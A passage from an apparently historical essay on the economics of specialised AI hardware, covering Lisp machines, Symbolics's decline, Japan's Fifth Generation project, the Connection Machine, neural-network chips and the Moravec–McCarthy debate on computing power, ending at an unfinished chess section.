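Two of his results show how much depended on software. On the VAX-11/780, Franz Lisp took 21 to 145 seconds to run Boyer, depending on how the system handled function calls. On the DEC 2060, a late PDP-10 model, compiled Lisp ran TAK in 0.48 seconds, while a version hand-tuned in machine instructions for Gabriel's study took 0.255. With good enough code, the old PDP-10 design could therefore beat the 3600 on TAK, but no compiler of the time produced such code.

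### What type checks cost on a RISC chip

The Sun 4/260 had a RISC (reduced instruction set computer) processor. A RISC chip has a small number of simple instructions, most of which take one clock cycle, and leaves complicated operations to software. The processor's designers had chosen its instructions mainly by studying Pascal and C programs, so it was unclear how well the processor would suit Lisp.

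Steenkiste and Hennessy, in *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor* (1986), measured this on MIPS-X, a Stanford chip with no special hardware for type tags. They adapted the Portable Standard Lisp compiler and ran 11 test programs, including three of Gabriel's. The chip did not exist yet, so they used a simulator. Because every instruction took one cycle, they could time each kind of work by counting instructions and idle cycles.

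The programs spent about 22% of their time inserting, removing and checking tags, and about another 25% on function calls. The 22% did not include type checks for reading or changing a list, because Portable Standard Lisp did not perform them. Adding those checks made the programs 14.6% slower on average.

These figures give a rough limit on what tag hardware could have saved. Take a program that needs 100 seconds without the list checks:

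1. With the checks, it needs 114.6 seconds.
2. Perfect tag hardware would remove the 14.6 seconds, and also the 22 seconds of other tag handling, which leaves 78.
3. The program would run 114.6 ÷ 78 = 1.47 times as fast.

Single-processor performance was improving by about 52% a year, so the speedup from tag hardware equaled roughly one year of ordinary progress. A Lisp machine that came out a year late could lose the whole benefit. This estimate counts only processor cycles for an average program and excludes the extra function calls that checked arithmetic needed.

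Programs that did a lot of arithmetic fared much worse. Adding two numbers that were already in the processor took one cycle without checks and 59 with them, because Portable Standard Lisp sent every checked addition to a general routine. The 3600 could do a checked integer addition in one cycle. Switching off the checks made TAK 6.3 times as fast on MIPS-X, but risked wrong answers when a number became too large. Steenkiste and Hennessy suggested the safer remedy of testing for ordinary integers first and calling the general routine only if the test failed.

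Compilers could also choose tags that fitted ordinary arithmetic. Moss, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, described one such scheme in 1991. Integers end in the two bits 00 and pointers in 01. An integer n is then stored as 4n, and since 4a + 4b = 4(a + b), the processor can add two integers without removing or replacing their tags. To follow a pointer, the program subtracts 1 from the distance it adds to the address, which cancels the tag without an extra instruction. Some RISC chips, including Sun's, also had an add instruction that detected a wrong tag. In the usual case, this single instruction replaced the long sequence of checks. It needed very little extra circuitry, and Sun could include it in a chip that it sold mostly to people who never used Lisp.

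Other savings required changes only to the compiler. Creating a list node took 19 cycles on MIPS-X because the program called a function each time, and creating nodes took up about 11% of running time. Steenkiste and Hennessy estimated that putting the instructions directly into the program and keeping the address of free memory in the processor would reduce that share to about 3%.

### Garbage collection in software

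Newer garbage collectors that concentrate on recent objects can work without the Lisp machines' check on every pointer a program fetches. They mainly have to detect when a program changes an old object to point to a new one, which software can do by checking pointer writes to existing objects.

The measurements on MIPS-X suggest why this worked well for Lisp. For every list node they created, the programs read a car or cdr about 26 times and changed one 0.33 times. Reads were therefore about 80 times as common as changes, so a few extra instructions on each change added little to the total.

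A traditional garbage collector runs less often when a computer has more memory. When Steenkiste and Hennessy reran a program with so little memory that the collector had to run repeatedly, collection took about half of the running time. On the Sun that Gabriel tested, garbage collection added 15 seconds to the 31 that the Boyer benchmark needed. As memory chips became cheaper, programs spent less time on garbage collection on every kind of computer.

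### Prices and productivity

In 1988 a system in the Symbolics 3600 series cost between $36,000 and $125,000. A Sun that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000, according to Graylin and colleagues. Dividing the prices gives 2.6 at the low end and 8.9 at the high end. If the computer were the only cost, a programmer with a Symbolics machine would therefore have had to get 2.6 to 9 times as much done as one with a Sun. (A $14,000 Sun was an entry-level model, slower than the 3/260 and 4/260 in the table.)

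Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics for most of the 1980s, claimed that its machines made Lisp programmers ten times as productive as a VAX or similar computer did. A gain that large would have justified even the highest price, but Graylin and colleagues report no measurements to support the claim. They also note that programmers had to learn a large new set of commands and menus before they saw any benefit. Noftsker's comparison was also with a VAX rather than a later workstation.

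Including salaries reduces the productivity gain needed to justify buying a Lisp machine. If a programmer costs $60,000 a year and a computer lasts three years, a programmer and a Sun together cost $194,000 over those three years, compared with $216,000 for a programmer with the cheapest Symbolics machine and $305,000 with the most expensive. The Lisp machine then pays for itself if it makes the programmer 1.1 to 1.6 times as productive, depending on the model. The salary is an assumption, but any realistic figure would greatly reduce the required gain. Laboratories that employed good Lisp programmers could therefore reasonably keep buying Lisp machines after workstations had caught up in speed.

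Better programming tools were of no use to a company that wanted to run a finished program on a hundred desks. Its employees did no programming, so the tools did not offset the Lisp machine's higher price. Weinreb distinguishes customers who developed software on Symbolics machines from those who only ran applications written by others. He says Symbolics did well with the developers, but its managers knew that the company could really succeed only if it also won the customers who ran applications.

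### The fall in sales

The market for Lisp machines was worth about $200 million in 1986, according to Phillips. Symbolics had 58% of it, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. A year earlier the whole market had been about $85 million.

Symbolics's own accounts, as Graylin and colleagues report them, show the decline that followed (in millions of dollars):

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
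|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Symbolics' product revenue fell by 45% in two years, but its revenue from services such as training and consulting doubled. This suggests that existing customers kept using their machines while fewer people bought new ones. Symbolics lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987, according to a magazine article reprinted in *Re: Symbolics stock* (Horton, 1988). By early 1988 the company had lost money for six quarters in a row, so the losses must have begun around the second half of 1986.

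LMI filed for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987. It had sales of only $10 million in 1984, had raised $40 million from investors by the end of 1985, and had been losing money for years. Xerox moved its AI systems business into a separate company, Envos, in 1988 and closed it in 1989. Texas Instruments stopped making the Explorer early in 1991. Symbolics lasted longest and filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 1993.

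### Lisp chips for the Macintosh and the Sun

Before they gave up, Texas Instruments and Symbolics tried to sell Lisp processors as add-ons for other companies' computers. In March 1988 Texas Instruments announced the microExplorer, an Apple Macintosh II with a Lisp chip on a plug-in board. It cost $15,000 to $25,000, or $10,000 for customers who already had the Macintosh. According to the article that Horton reprinted, it ran about two and a half times as fast as the original Explorer, which cost $40,000, and ran Lisp faster than similarly priced workstations. The whole Explorer line was gone three years later, so poor speed for the price can hardly be the only reason it failed.

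Symbolics followed in 1988 with the MacIvory, a Macintosh board that carried the company's own Lisp chip, the Ivory. It announced a version for Sun workstations in 1989. Customers could run ordinary software and Lisp on the same computer, but Symbolics still had to design a processor for a small market. Graylin and colleagues report that the machines based on the Ivory were about two years late, and that investors had forced the company to delay or cut work on the chip.

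Weinreb thinks Symbolics kept choosing the wrong partners. The Macintosh was not the leading personal computer, and Apple later dropped the type of connector the MacIvory used. Symbolics eventually gave up on its own chips and turned to DEC's Alpha, a fast general-purpose processor whose owners later discontinued it.

### Why customers refused a dedicated machine

The companies that wrote expert systems heard buyers' objections most directly. Palladian Software, founded in 1984, built programs that advised managers on investments and factory operations. Its Financial Advisor cost $95,000 in 1985 and ran on Symbolics machines. In March 1987 Palladian moved its financial software to Apollo workstations to lower the price and reach more customers. Its founder, Phil Cooper, later told Phillips that the company had been too slow to leave Lisp and that its problem had been price more than competition.

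Another Palladian product shows how quickly prices were falling. The company charged $136,000 for its Operations Advisor in 1987 and sold the product to another firm, Carnegie Group, that year. By 1990 Carnegie's version ran on a personal computer and cost $4,000. Palladian had closed in May 1989, after spending most of the more than $20 million invested in it. It had never earned much more than about $3 million a year.

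Applied Expert Systems, known as Apex, wrote a program for financial planners that ran only on Xerox Lisp machines. In 1985 it agreed to buy 1,000 of the machines for $20 million, to resell with the program. Potential customers did not want to install special hardware, but many did not use computers at all, and some feared the program would replace them. Then changes in tax law led Apex's largest customer to withdraw, and revenue dropped from $8–9 million to $2 million. Apex would probably have had serious trouble even if its program had run on other computers.

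Lisp machines were often hard to integrate with a company's existing systems. An expert system in a bank or factory needed data from the company's other programs, which were almost never in Lisp, so somebody had to write code to connect them, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. Computer departments also preferred to buy hardware from one or two suppliers, and a Symbolics machine added another supplier, operating system and language. Noftsker admitted that a well-written database ran faster on a VAX than on his company's machines.

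Neuron Data avoided these problems by writing its expert-system software in C. It began on the Macintosh in 1986, moved to Unix workstations, VAXes and PCs, and became the largest seller of AI tools, with more than 10,000 licences. But according to Phillips, customers built interesting programs with the software and never put them into regular use. Using ordinary hardware helped Neuron Data sell its product and survive, but it didn't make expert systems easy to use.

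Most software firms would not limit their sales to the few thousand people who owned a Lisp machine. Since few programs were available, the number of owners stayed small. The exception for Symbolics was ICAD, whose computer-aided design system ran only on Symbolics machines. Weinreb says no other company ever made such a product.

### Rival explanations for the collapse

Weinreb calls the student paper by Graylin and colleagues excellent, and agrees that Symbolics lacked a common purpose, spent wildly and let its engineers follow whatever interested them. He gives more weight than the students do to changes outside the company: cheap workstations, better Lisp compilers and a growing stock of Unix software. The students accept that Sun's machines did the most harm, but argue that a better-run Symbolics could have responded.

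There is plenty of evidence that Symbolics was badly managed. In 1987 it spent twice the industry average on research and development. It made its own monitors because its engineers disliked the ones on sale. It signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need, and its chairman and its president fought until the board removed both in early 1988. Customers could not buy its software without the machine, and Symbolics did not fully switch to selling software until 1993. The strongest objection to management as the main cause is that Texas Instruments and Xerox, large companies with other sources of income, also left the market. Four makers with very different managers and finances all failed within six years. Even Knight, who blamed Symbolics's management for much of its trouble, told Phillips that the company would probably have struggled under better leaders.

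Competition from workstations best fits the timing of Symbolics's decline. The company's losses began about a year after the Sun-3 went on sale and before the RISC-based Suns appeared. Weinreb dates the backlash against expert systems to around 1988, and Phillips places the cuts in military research funding in the late 1980s. The backlash and the cuts came too late to have started the decline, though they could have deepened it.

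Speed and price were only part of the workstations' appeal. Weinreb complains that the MIT paper does not address why Apollo failed. Apollo used the same Motorola processors as Sun but had its own operating system, and Hewlett-Packard bought the company in 1989. Unix let a software firm write one program and, with only modest changes, sell it to owners of several makes of workstation. On this view, a Lisp machine would have had trouble even at Sun's price, which fits the microExplorer's disappointing history.

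Graylin and colleagues also argue that Symbolics ran out of customers. They quote an industry analyst's estimate of 7,000 Lisp machines worldwide in 1988, perhaps more than there were experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls this hyperbole and denies that Symbolics ignored the wider market. He says its managers constantly talked about selling through other software and hardware companies, but succeeded only with ICAD. Withington adds that general users had little use for the features that made the machine ideal for Lisp, so attempts to sell it for other kinds of software engineering faltered. The market was probably saturated at Lisp machine prices. Gold Hill, which sold its Lisp for $495, sold almost as many copies in two years as there were Lisp machines in the world, although mostly for teaching and simple expert systems.

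Lower demand for Lisp and expert systems has to be part of the explanation for the Lisp machine's decline, alongside competition from cheaper hardware. If workstations had simply taken over the Lisp machine's customers, the companies that sold Lisp for workstations and PCs should have prospered. Instead, Lucid's revenue peaked at about $5 million, and Gold Hill shrank from 85 employees to about ten by March 1990. Software costs much less than a computer, so Lucid's figure does not rule out a large number of users, but both firms found that the market they had counted on never appeared. The wider AI business also fell short of 1986 forecasts, which put its 1990 sales at between $2 billion and $12 billion. Actual revenue was around $400 million.

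The evidence on military money is weaker. Graylin and colleagues link Symbolics's rise and fall to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the American plan to shoot down missiles from space. They say part of the fall in sales coincided with the end of the programme, but the programme continued until 1993. Weinreb doubts Star Wars paid for many of the machines. He says the money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that Graylin and colleagues' argument works if DARPA is substituted for Star Wars. Neither account gives the share of sales that depended on such grants, so they don't show how much the cuts cost Symbolics.

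The machines still had admirers. Years later, while working on an airline reservation system in Common Lisp on ordinary computers, Weinreb wished he had a Lisp machine again. Judging by its title, Tim Bradshaw's essay *The lost cause of the Lisp machines* (2025) takes the opposite view. By 1999, according to Phillips, an emulator on a DEC Alpha could run Symbolics's software about as fast as Symbolics's own chips ever had.

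## Why specialised computers lost to general-purpose chips

Lisp machines were one of several kinds of computer that laboratories designed for AI in the 1980s. Japan spent a decade on machines for logical reasoning, a company near MIT built one with 65,536 small processors, and several chipmakers made circuits for neural networks. Almost none of these designs survived the 1990s. Their makers had different goals and made different mistakes, but they all had to spread their design costs over few buyers. Designing a processor costs about as much for a thousand buyers as for a million, and general-purpose chips got faster every year.

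### Fixed costs and the sales that pay for them

In 1969 Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, asked Intel for a chip that would only run its calculator. Intel instead designed a general-purpose processor that could be programmed to work as a calculator, and delivered it in 1971 as the Intel 4004. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, use this decision to introduce a cycle that lasted for decades. Sales of a general-purpose chip pay for the design of a better and cheaper one. That chip attracts new kinds of buyers, whose money funds the next design, while a calculator chip can be funded only by calculator sales.

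The cost of each chip is the cost of making it plus an equal share of the design cost, so it falls as the maker sells more copies. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that in 2018 a specialised chip cost about $30 million to develop with older manufacturing technology, or $80 million with the latest, and about $50 per copy to make. With a development cost of $30 million, each chip costs about $3,050 if the maker sells 10,000 and about $80 if it sells a million. A maker with few sales can charge more, which drives customers away, or release new designs less often, which lets its chips fall behind.

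Household electric motors, unlike computers, moved from general-purpose to specialised designs. Around 1917 Hamilton-Beach sold an $11.50 motor that people could attach to several hand-powered appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. The shared motor disappeared, and a hand-held fan and a blender now contain very different motors. Thompson and Spanuth think this happened because motor performance per dollar improved too slowly for one design to be both strong enough for a blender and cheap enough for a fan. This single comparison is weak evidence, but it shows why their argument depends on how fast the general-purpose product improves.

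### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a specialised machine starts out A times as fast as a general-purpose one, and general-purpose chips improve by a fraction g each year. After t years they are (1+g)^t times as fast as they were. They catch up when (1+g)^t = A, so the lead lasts

t = ln A / ln(1+g) years.

| Initial lead (A) | At 50% a year | At 22% a year | At 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 5.3 years |
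| 2 times | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 9.0 years |
| 5 times | 4.0 years | 8.1 years | 20.9 years |
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 11.6 years | 29.9 years |

The first row roughly describes the Lisp machine, since Steenkiste and Hennessy's measurements imply that perfect tag hardware would have made an average program about 1.5 times as fast.

The size of A depends heavily on the program. Specialised chips do best when many calculations can run at once, the calculations arrive in a predictable order, each needs little data from memory, and low precision is good enough. A Lisp program that follows pointers from node to node has almost none of these properties. Neural networks have all four, which is probably the main reason specialised hardware eventually worked much better for them.

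The formula leaves out at least four things. First, the specialised maker can also release new models, using the same manufacturing advances as everyone else. If general-purpose chips improve by 50% a year and a new specialised model restores a fivefold lead every two years, the lead never falls below 2.2-fold. If new models take four years, general-purpose chips catch up just before each one arrives. But a maker who redesigns twice as often pays for twice as many designs, and needs enough sales to cover them.

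A buyer who can split the work among several machines should also consider price, by measuring A in speed per dollar. A machine that is five times as fast but costs 2.5 times as much then has an A of only 2, so its lead lasts 1.7 years at 50% a year, instead of four.

Software can further shorten a specialised machine's lead, as better Lisp compilers for ordinary computers did in the 1980s. The specialised machine's compiler can improve too, but fewer people work on it.

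Finally, the cost of rewriting software keeps users away from specialised hardware, but it also discourages those who have already switched from going back. Thompson and Spanuth assume that rewriting a program costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for 100,000 lines. Rewriting Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would cost around $500 million. Common Lisp lowered this cost for owners of Lisp machines, which probably made it easier for them to move to general-purpose computers.

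### Break-even sales in Thompson and Spanuth's model

Thompson and Spanuth's model includes price and sales. A buyer can spend a fixed sum on one specialised chip or on a series of general-purpose chips, each faster than the one before. The buyer picks whichever does more total work over the period that the money would last.

1. The specialised chip runs at a constant speed, A times the starting speed of the general-purpose chip. Its total work is A × T.
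2. The general-purpose chip starts at speed 1 and improves by g a year. Adding up its work over T years gives ((1+g)^T − 1) / ln(1+g).
3. The two totals are equal when A = ((1+g)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1+g)).
4. T depends on the price. If the buyer keeps each general-purpose chip for m years, and a specialised chip costs as much as three of them, then T is 3m.
5. A specialised chip costs v + F/N. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a general-purpose chip costs 2v, half for manufacturing and half for its share of the design. This makes T = (m/2) × (1 + F/(vN)).

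Specialised hardware does better under the model than under the simple formula, because the model includes the work a chip did before it fell behind. If general-purpose chips get 50% faster each year, a specialised chip loses a fivefold lead after four years, but the general-purpose option takes about six and a half years to catch up in total work done.

Thompson and Spanuth set F at $30 million, v at $50 and m at four years. For g they use official US estimates of how fast processors improved per dollar, which were 48% a year in 2000–2004 and 8% in 2008–2013. The table shows how many chips the maker has to sell before the specialised design is worth buying.

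| Initial lead | Break-even sales at 48% a year | Break-even sales at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

I would not take the smallest of these volumes literally.

If the maker sells only 27,000 chips, each one costs about $1,160, as much as 11.6 general-purpose chips, so in the model the buyer uses it for 46 years. In a more realistic case, the maker sells 150,000 and the chip has to last ten years. To break even at that volume, it must be 12.6 times as fast as a general-purpose chip if general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, but only 1.5 times as fast if they improve by 8%. These rates of improvement are also uncertain, because official price indexes have differed a lot from direct measures of speed, including Nordhaus's.

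Chips cost less to design in the 1980s, which lowers the break-even sales volume in proportion. Even at a tenth of the 2018 design cost, a specialised chip with a twofold lead would need 100,000 sales to break even if general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year. An analyst put the number of Lisp machines worldwide at 7,000 in 1988. The comparison is rough, because a Lisp machine was a complete computer with many expensive parts, but the required sales are about 14 times the analyst's figure, which leaves a lot of room for error.

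### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. The work took place at a new institute, ICOT, with researchers on loan from Japanese computer manufacturers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. The project alarmed AI researchers and companies abroad, and Britain responded in 1983 with its own programme, according to Phillips.

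ICOT based its machines on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of steps. Given the facts that Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carl's mother, and a rule defining a grandmother, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Applying a rule once is a logical inference, and ICOT measured speed in inferences per second. It first built single-processor machines and then five models of a parallel inference machine, or PIM. Like the Symbolics 3600, the PIMs had hardware for type tags. Their operating system and programs were written in KL1, a parallel logic language that ICOT had designed.

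The project met its main technical target. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) reports a speed of 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range, and calls KL1 an excellent system for parallel logic programming. One of the best results came from MGTP, a theorem prover. Its searches branch unpredictably, which makes them hard to divide among processors, yet its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. MGTP also proved some open problems in algebra, according to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994).

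Ordinary processors had overtaken the PIM's by then. ICOT's *Parallel Inference System* rates one PIM processor at 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second, where a reduction is roughly one inference. In November 1993 ICOT released KLIC, a program that translates KL1 into C to run on Unix computers. Uchida gives its speed as 2 million inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a DEC computer. The DEC machine was about 6 to 12 times as fast as a single PIM processor, although the tests behind the two figures may differ. ICOT rated its 512-processor PIM at about 250 million reductions a second, so matching it would still have taken about 68 DEC machines on a program that could keep every processor busy.

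*ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) says that most foreign researchers who knew the project well regarded its lack of commercially competitive machines as its main failure. Tick thought critics could fairly accuse ICOT of naively trying to overtake RISC chips that improved every year, but he valued the project for training a generation of computer scientists. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, date the shift towards general-purpose hardware to 1985 and say ICOT was not flexible enough to follow it. They would have preferred small additions to ordinary RISC chips, such as support for tags, which is close to what Sun did.

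Most of these reviewers worked on logic programming and wanted ICOT to continue, so their praise for the software is weaker evidence than it looks. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, jokingly describes the evaluation workshop as psychological warfare by the "Logic Programming Mafia" against two MITI officials. The reviewers agreed that the software had less influence because it ran only on ICOT's own machines.

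KLIC helps separate the effect of the hardware from that of weak demand. After 1993 anyone with a Unix workstation could run KL1 programs fast and for free. More than 2,100 people had downloaded ICOT's software by late 1994, and dozens of universities used KLIC for teaching. But a committee that MITI set up around the end of the main project judged the results too far from market needs for companies to sell within a few years. Feigenbaum and Shrobe likewise attribute the manufacturers' loss of interest to the lack of useful applications and a language outside the mainstream. Cheaper chips made the PIM pointless, but the technology would probably have found few customers on any hardware.

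### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine as a graduate student at MIT's AI Laboratory. He thought ordinary computers were bad at recognising faces and places because they handle one piece of data at a time, while a brain handles millions at once. In 1983 he helped found Thinking Machines to build his design, and the following year DARPA gave the company a multiyear contract for $4.5 million. The first model, the CM-1, had up to 65,536 processors that all carried out the same instruction at once, each on its own data. Each processor worked on one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps.

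*Final Report*, an MIT student history of Thinking Machines, gives the CM-1's speed as 1,000 MIPS, and *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) gives its price as $5 million. That is 200 MIPS per million dollars, compared with 57 for the Sun-3 workstation of 1985. The CM-1 was therefore about 3.5 times as fast per dollar, but only on programs that could use all of its processors. At Nordhaus's rate of improvement in speed per dollar for that decade, 110% a year, that lead would last 1.7 years.

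Few AI laboratories could afford the CM-1, and it had little to offer other scientists because it could not run Fortran and had no floating-point hardware. Thinking Machines sold seven, most of them with DARPA subsidies. The CM-2 added Fortran and floating-point units, and the company began to target oil companies and scientists instead of AI researchers. Dave Waltz, who ran its AI group, told Taubes that many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point units and ignored the specialised one-bit processors.

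Meanwhile, competitors were building parallel computers from smaller numbers of mass-produced processors, which were cheap and could run existing software. Hillis chose the same approach for the CM-5 after 18 months of argument inside the company. When Thinking Machines announced the CM-5 in late 1991, it was slower than the CM-2, partly because the standard chips it needed were not ready.

Thinking Machines' sales reached about $65 million in 1990, but that figure overstated demand. In 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that DARPA had paid part or all of the price of about 24 of the company's Connection Machines. The subsidies totalled $55 million, a fifth of all the revenue the company had ever earned. After the government ended this arrangement, Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992, and it filed for bankruptcy in August 1994.

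Taubes mostly blames Thinking Machines's bankruptcy on its managers, who were reluctant to pursue business customers and signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year. Their mistakes matter more here than Symbolics's mistakes did, because by the end Thinking Machines was selling computers based on standard chips. Weak demand from AI laboratories and a lack of software had already pushed the company away from its original market, and cheap processors then led it to abandon its original design, but none of this made bankruptcy inevitable.

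### Neural-network chips around 1990

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this many thousands of times in a fixed order. Around 1990 several companies built chips for this arithmetic. Intel's ETANN, announced in 1989, stored 10,240 weights as electric charges and could do about two billion multiplications a second. Adaptive Solutions, an Oregon company, put 64 small digital processors on one chip that could train networks as well as run them.

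In 1992, a Bell Laboratories chip called ANNA could recognise 1,000 handwritten characters a second with a network of 136,000 connections. About two years earlier, Bell researchers had reached roughly 30 digits a second with a smaller network on a commercial signal processor. Improving at 52% a year, general-purpose chips would have needed more than eight years to close a 33-fold gap in speed. Their improvement therefore can't fully explain why ANNA failed to find a market.

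Weak demand is a better explanation. Few organisations besides banks and post offices had large amounts of handwriting to read. According to Thompson and Spanuth, interest in neural networks faded after the mid-1990s because even a modest network needed more calculation than computers of the time could provide. ETANN and ANNA did little to overcome this obstacle, because they sped up the running of small networks that researchers had already trained elsewhere. Training took far more calculation and usually needed higher precision than these chips offered.

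### Specialised chips that found large markets

Signal processors, which filter and compress sound and radio signals, did much better. Texas Instruments' TMS32010, introduced in 1982, could multiply two 16-bit numbers in 200 nanoseconds, while Motorola's 68000 needed up to 70 clock cycles, or almost nine microseconds at 8 MHz. If general-purpose chips got 52% faster each year, they would need nine years to close that gap of about 44 times. Modems and later mobile phones also gave signal processors a mass market, so their makers could afford new designs long before general-purpose chips caught up.

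Phones also use specialised circuits to save battery power, since a circuit that does one job can use much less of it. The lead-time formula ignores this benefit. Thompson and Spanuth found that general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone chip by 2018. The rest included circuits for graphics and motion sensing, and every phone sold helped to pay for them.

Graphics chips had the same advantage in personal computers. Drawing an image involves similar calculations for a huge number of points, which suits a chip with many simple processors. Almost every computer has a screen, so people who bought computers for games or office work paid for one generation of graphics chips after another. Anyone who later wanted the chips for another use could buy them without paying for a separate design.

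A few specialised chips did not need a market. IBM built the chess chips in its Deep Blue computer to win a match, so their speed advantage only had to last until the match was over.

Large sales did not always lead to wider use, though. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which went into the PlayStation 3 game console in 2006. Sony sold tens of millions of the consoles, yet the partners ended the Cell line after three years, partly because the chip was hard to program. Console sales paid for the chip's design but did not produce the software that other buyers would have needed.

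## What faster processors did for chess and other tasks, 1976 to 2006

Cheap general-purpose processors gave AI laboratories more speed for their money, but researchers disagreed about whether a lack of speed was holding them back. Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford University in the 1970s, thought AI needed more computing power, while his adviser John McCarthy, the designer of Lisp, thought it needed more ideas. Chess is the best-measured test of the two views because players have numerical ratings and many programs' speeds are on record.

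### A millionfold shortage

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the PDP-10 with the human visual system:

1. The eye delivers about ten images a second, each of about a million points.
2. Judging by the thickness of the visual cortex, the brain applies about 1,000 simple operations to each image, such as picking out edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second.
3. A PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 × 256 points, or 160 seconds for a million points.
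4. The visual system therefore did the work of 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s.

Moravec cut this to 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. A second estimate, based on how often 40 billion neurons could switch on and off, put the whole brain at about a million times the computing power of the PDP-10. Both estimates involve a lot of guessing. Moravec wrote in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his figure for the brain rose a hundredfold over the next two decades.

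Hans Moravec compared AI to early aviation. Engineers with weak engines struggled to design an efficient wing, while those with strong engines got off the ground first and improved the wing later. In his view, brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed, and researchers wasted their time looking for solutions that needed less computing power and might not exist. Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" later made a similar case for general methods that use more compute.

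McCarthy almost certainly wrote *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned reply that survives in his computer files. It calls the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false". It argues that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers might be enough with the right programs. It also grants that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

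He also used Moravec's own figures to argue against him. If vision takes 1,000 operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force method, he could demonstrate it on a single picture.

That is a good answer to the claim that the methods were already known, but a weaker one to Moravec's other claim, that faster machines would let researchers find methods by experiment. Someone who needed 500 attempts to get a vision program right would have waited two and a half years for the results.

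McCarthy still argued in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". When a program needed a huge amount of computation to match a person, he took that as evidence that its designers did not understand the task.

### Three decades at 1 MIPS

In the 1990s Moravec added a historical argument. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. According to his book summary, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Spending per machine fell along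 with the price of computing power, so each generation of researchers got roughly the same speed.

The figure is approximate. For example, Sun rated its Sun-3 at 2 MIPS, while Moravec counts it as 1. But a twofold error hardly matters when the factor is 100,000.

After 1990, budgets per machine could not fall much further, and the power available to AI programs rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec notes that programs for reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles began to work well in the same years. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that had been open for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years, so a researcher in 1975 could have started it in principle but would have needed unusual confidence that the program would work.

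The economist Robin Hanson questioned what the 1 MIPS figure could explain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked why the field shouldn't dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest if progress depends on the speed of each researcher's computer. He also noted that Moravec's examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because those fields needed so much computing. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster processors might do little to solve those problems.

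Moravec replied that progress also takes trial and error by many people, so concentrating the machines would help only up to a point. Special hardware did not solve the problem either. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, the combined speed of two of the Sun workstations on his desk. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had vastly more power, but gave no direct evidence that slow computers were holding back the knowledge-based fields. The timing of the 1990s successes fits his view, though methods that learn from examples spread in the same years.

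### How a chess program searches

Chess programs largely avoided the 1 MIPS limit because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. The link between computer speed and playing skill is also simple in chess.

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of positions. From the current position it tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on to a fixed depth, measured in plies. A ply is one move by one side. The program scores the position at the end of each line, for instance by counting pieces, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

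A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, so each extra ply (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by about 35. Looking eight plies ahead means scoring 35^8, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found that move A keeps the game level. It then looks at move B and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen. It can drop B without checking the other replies, because they cannot make B better than A.

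If the program always tries the best moves first, alpha-beta reduces an eight-ply search to about 2 × 35^4, or 3 million, positions without changing the result. The work still grows exponentially with depth, but each extra ply multiplies it by about 5.9, the square root of 35, instead of 35.

### Belle against itself

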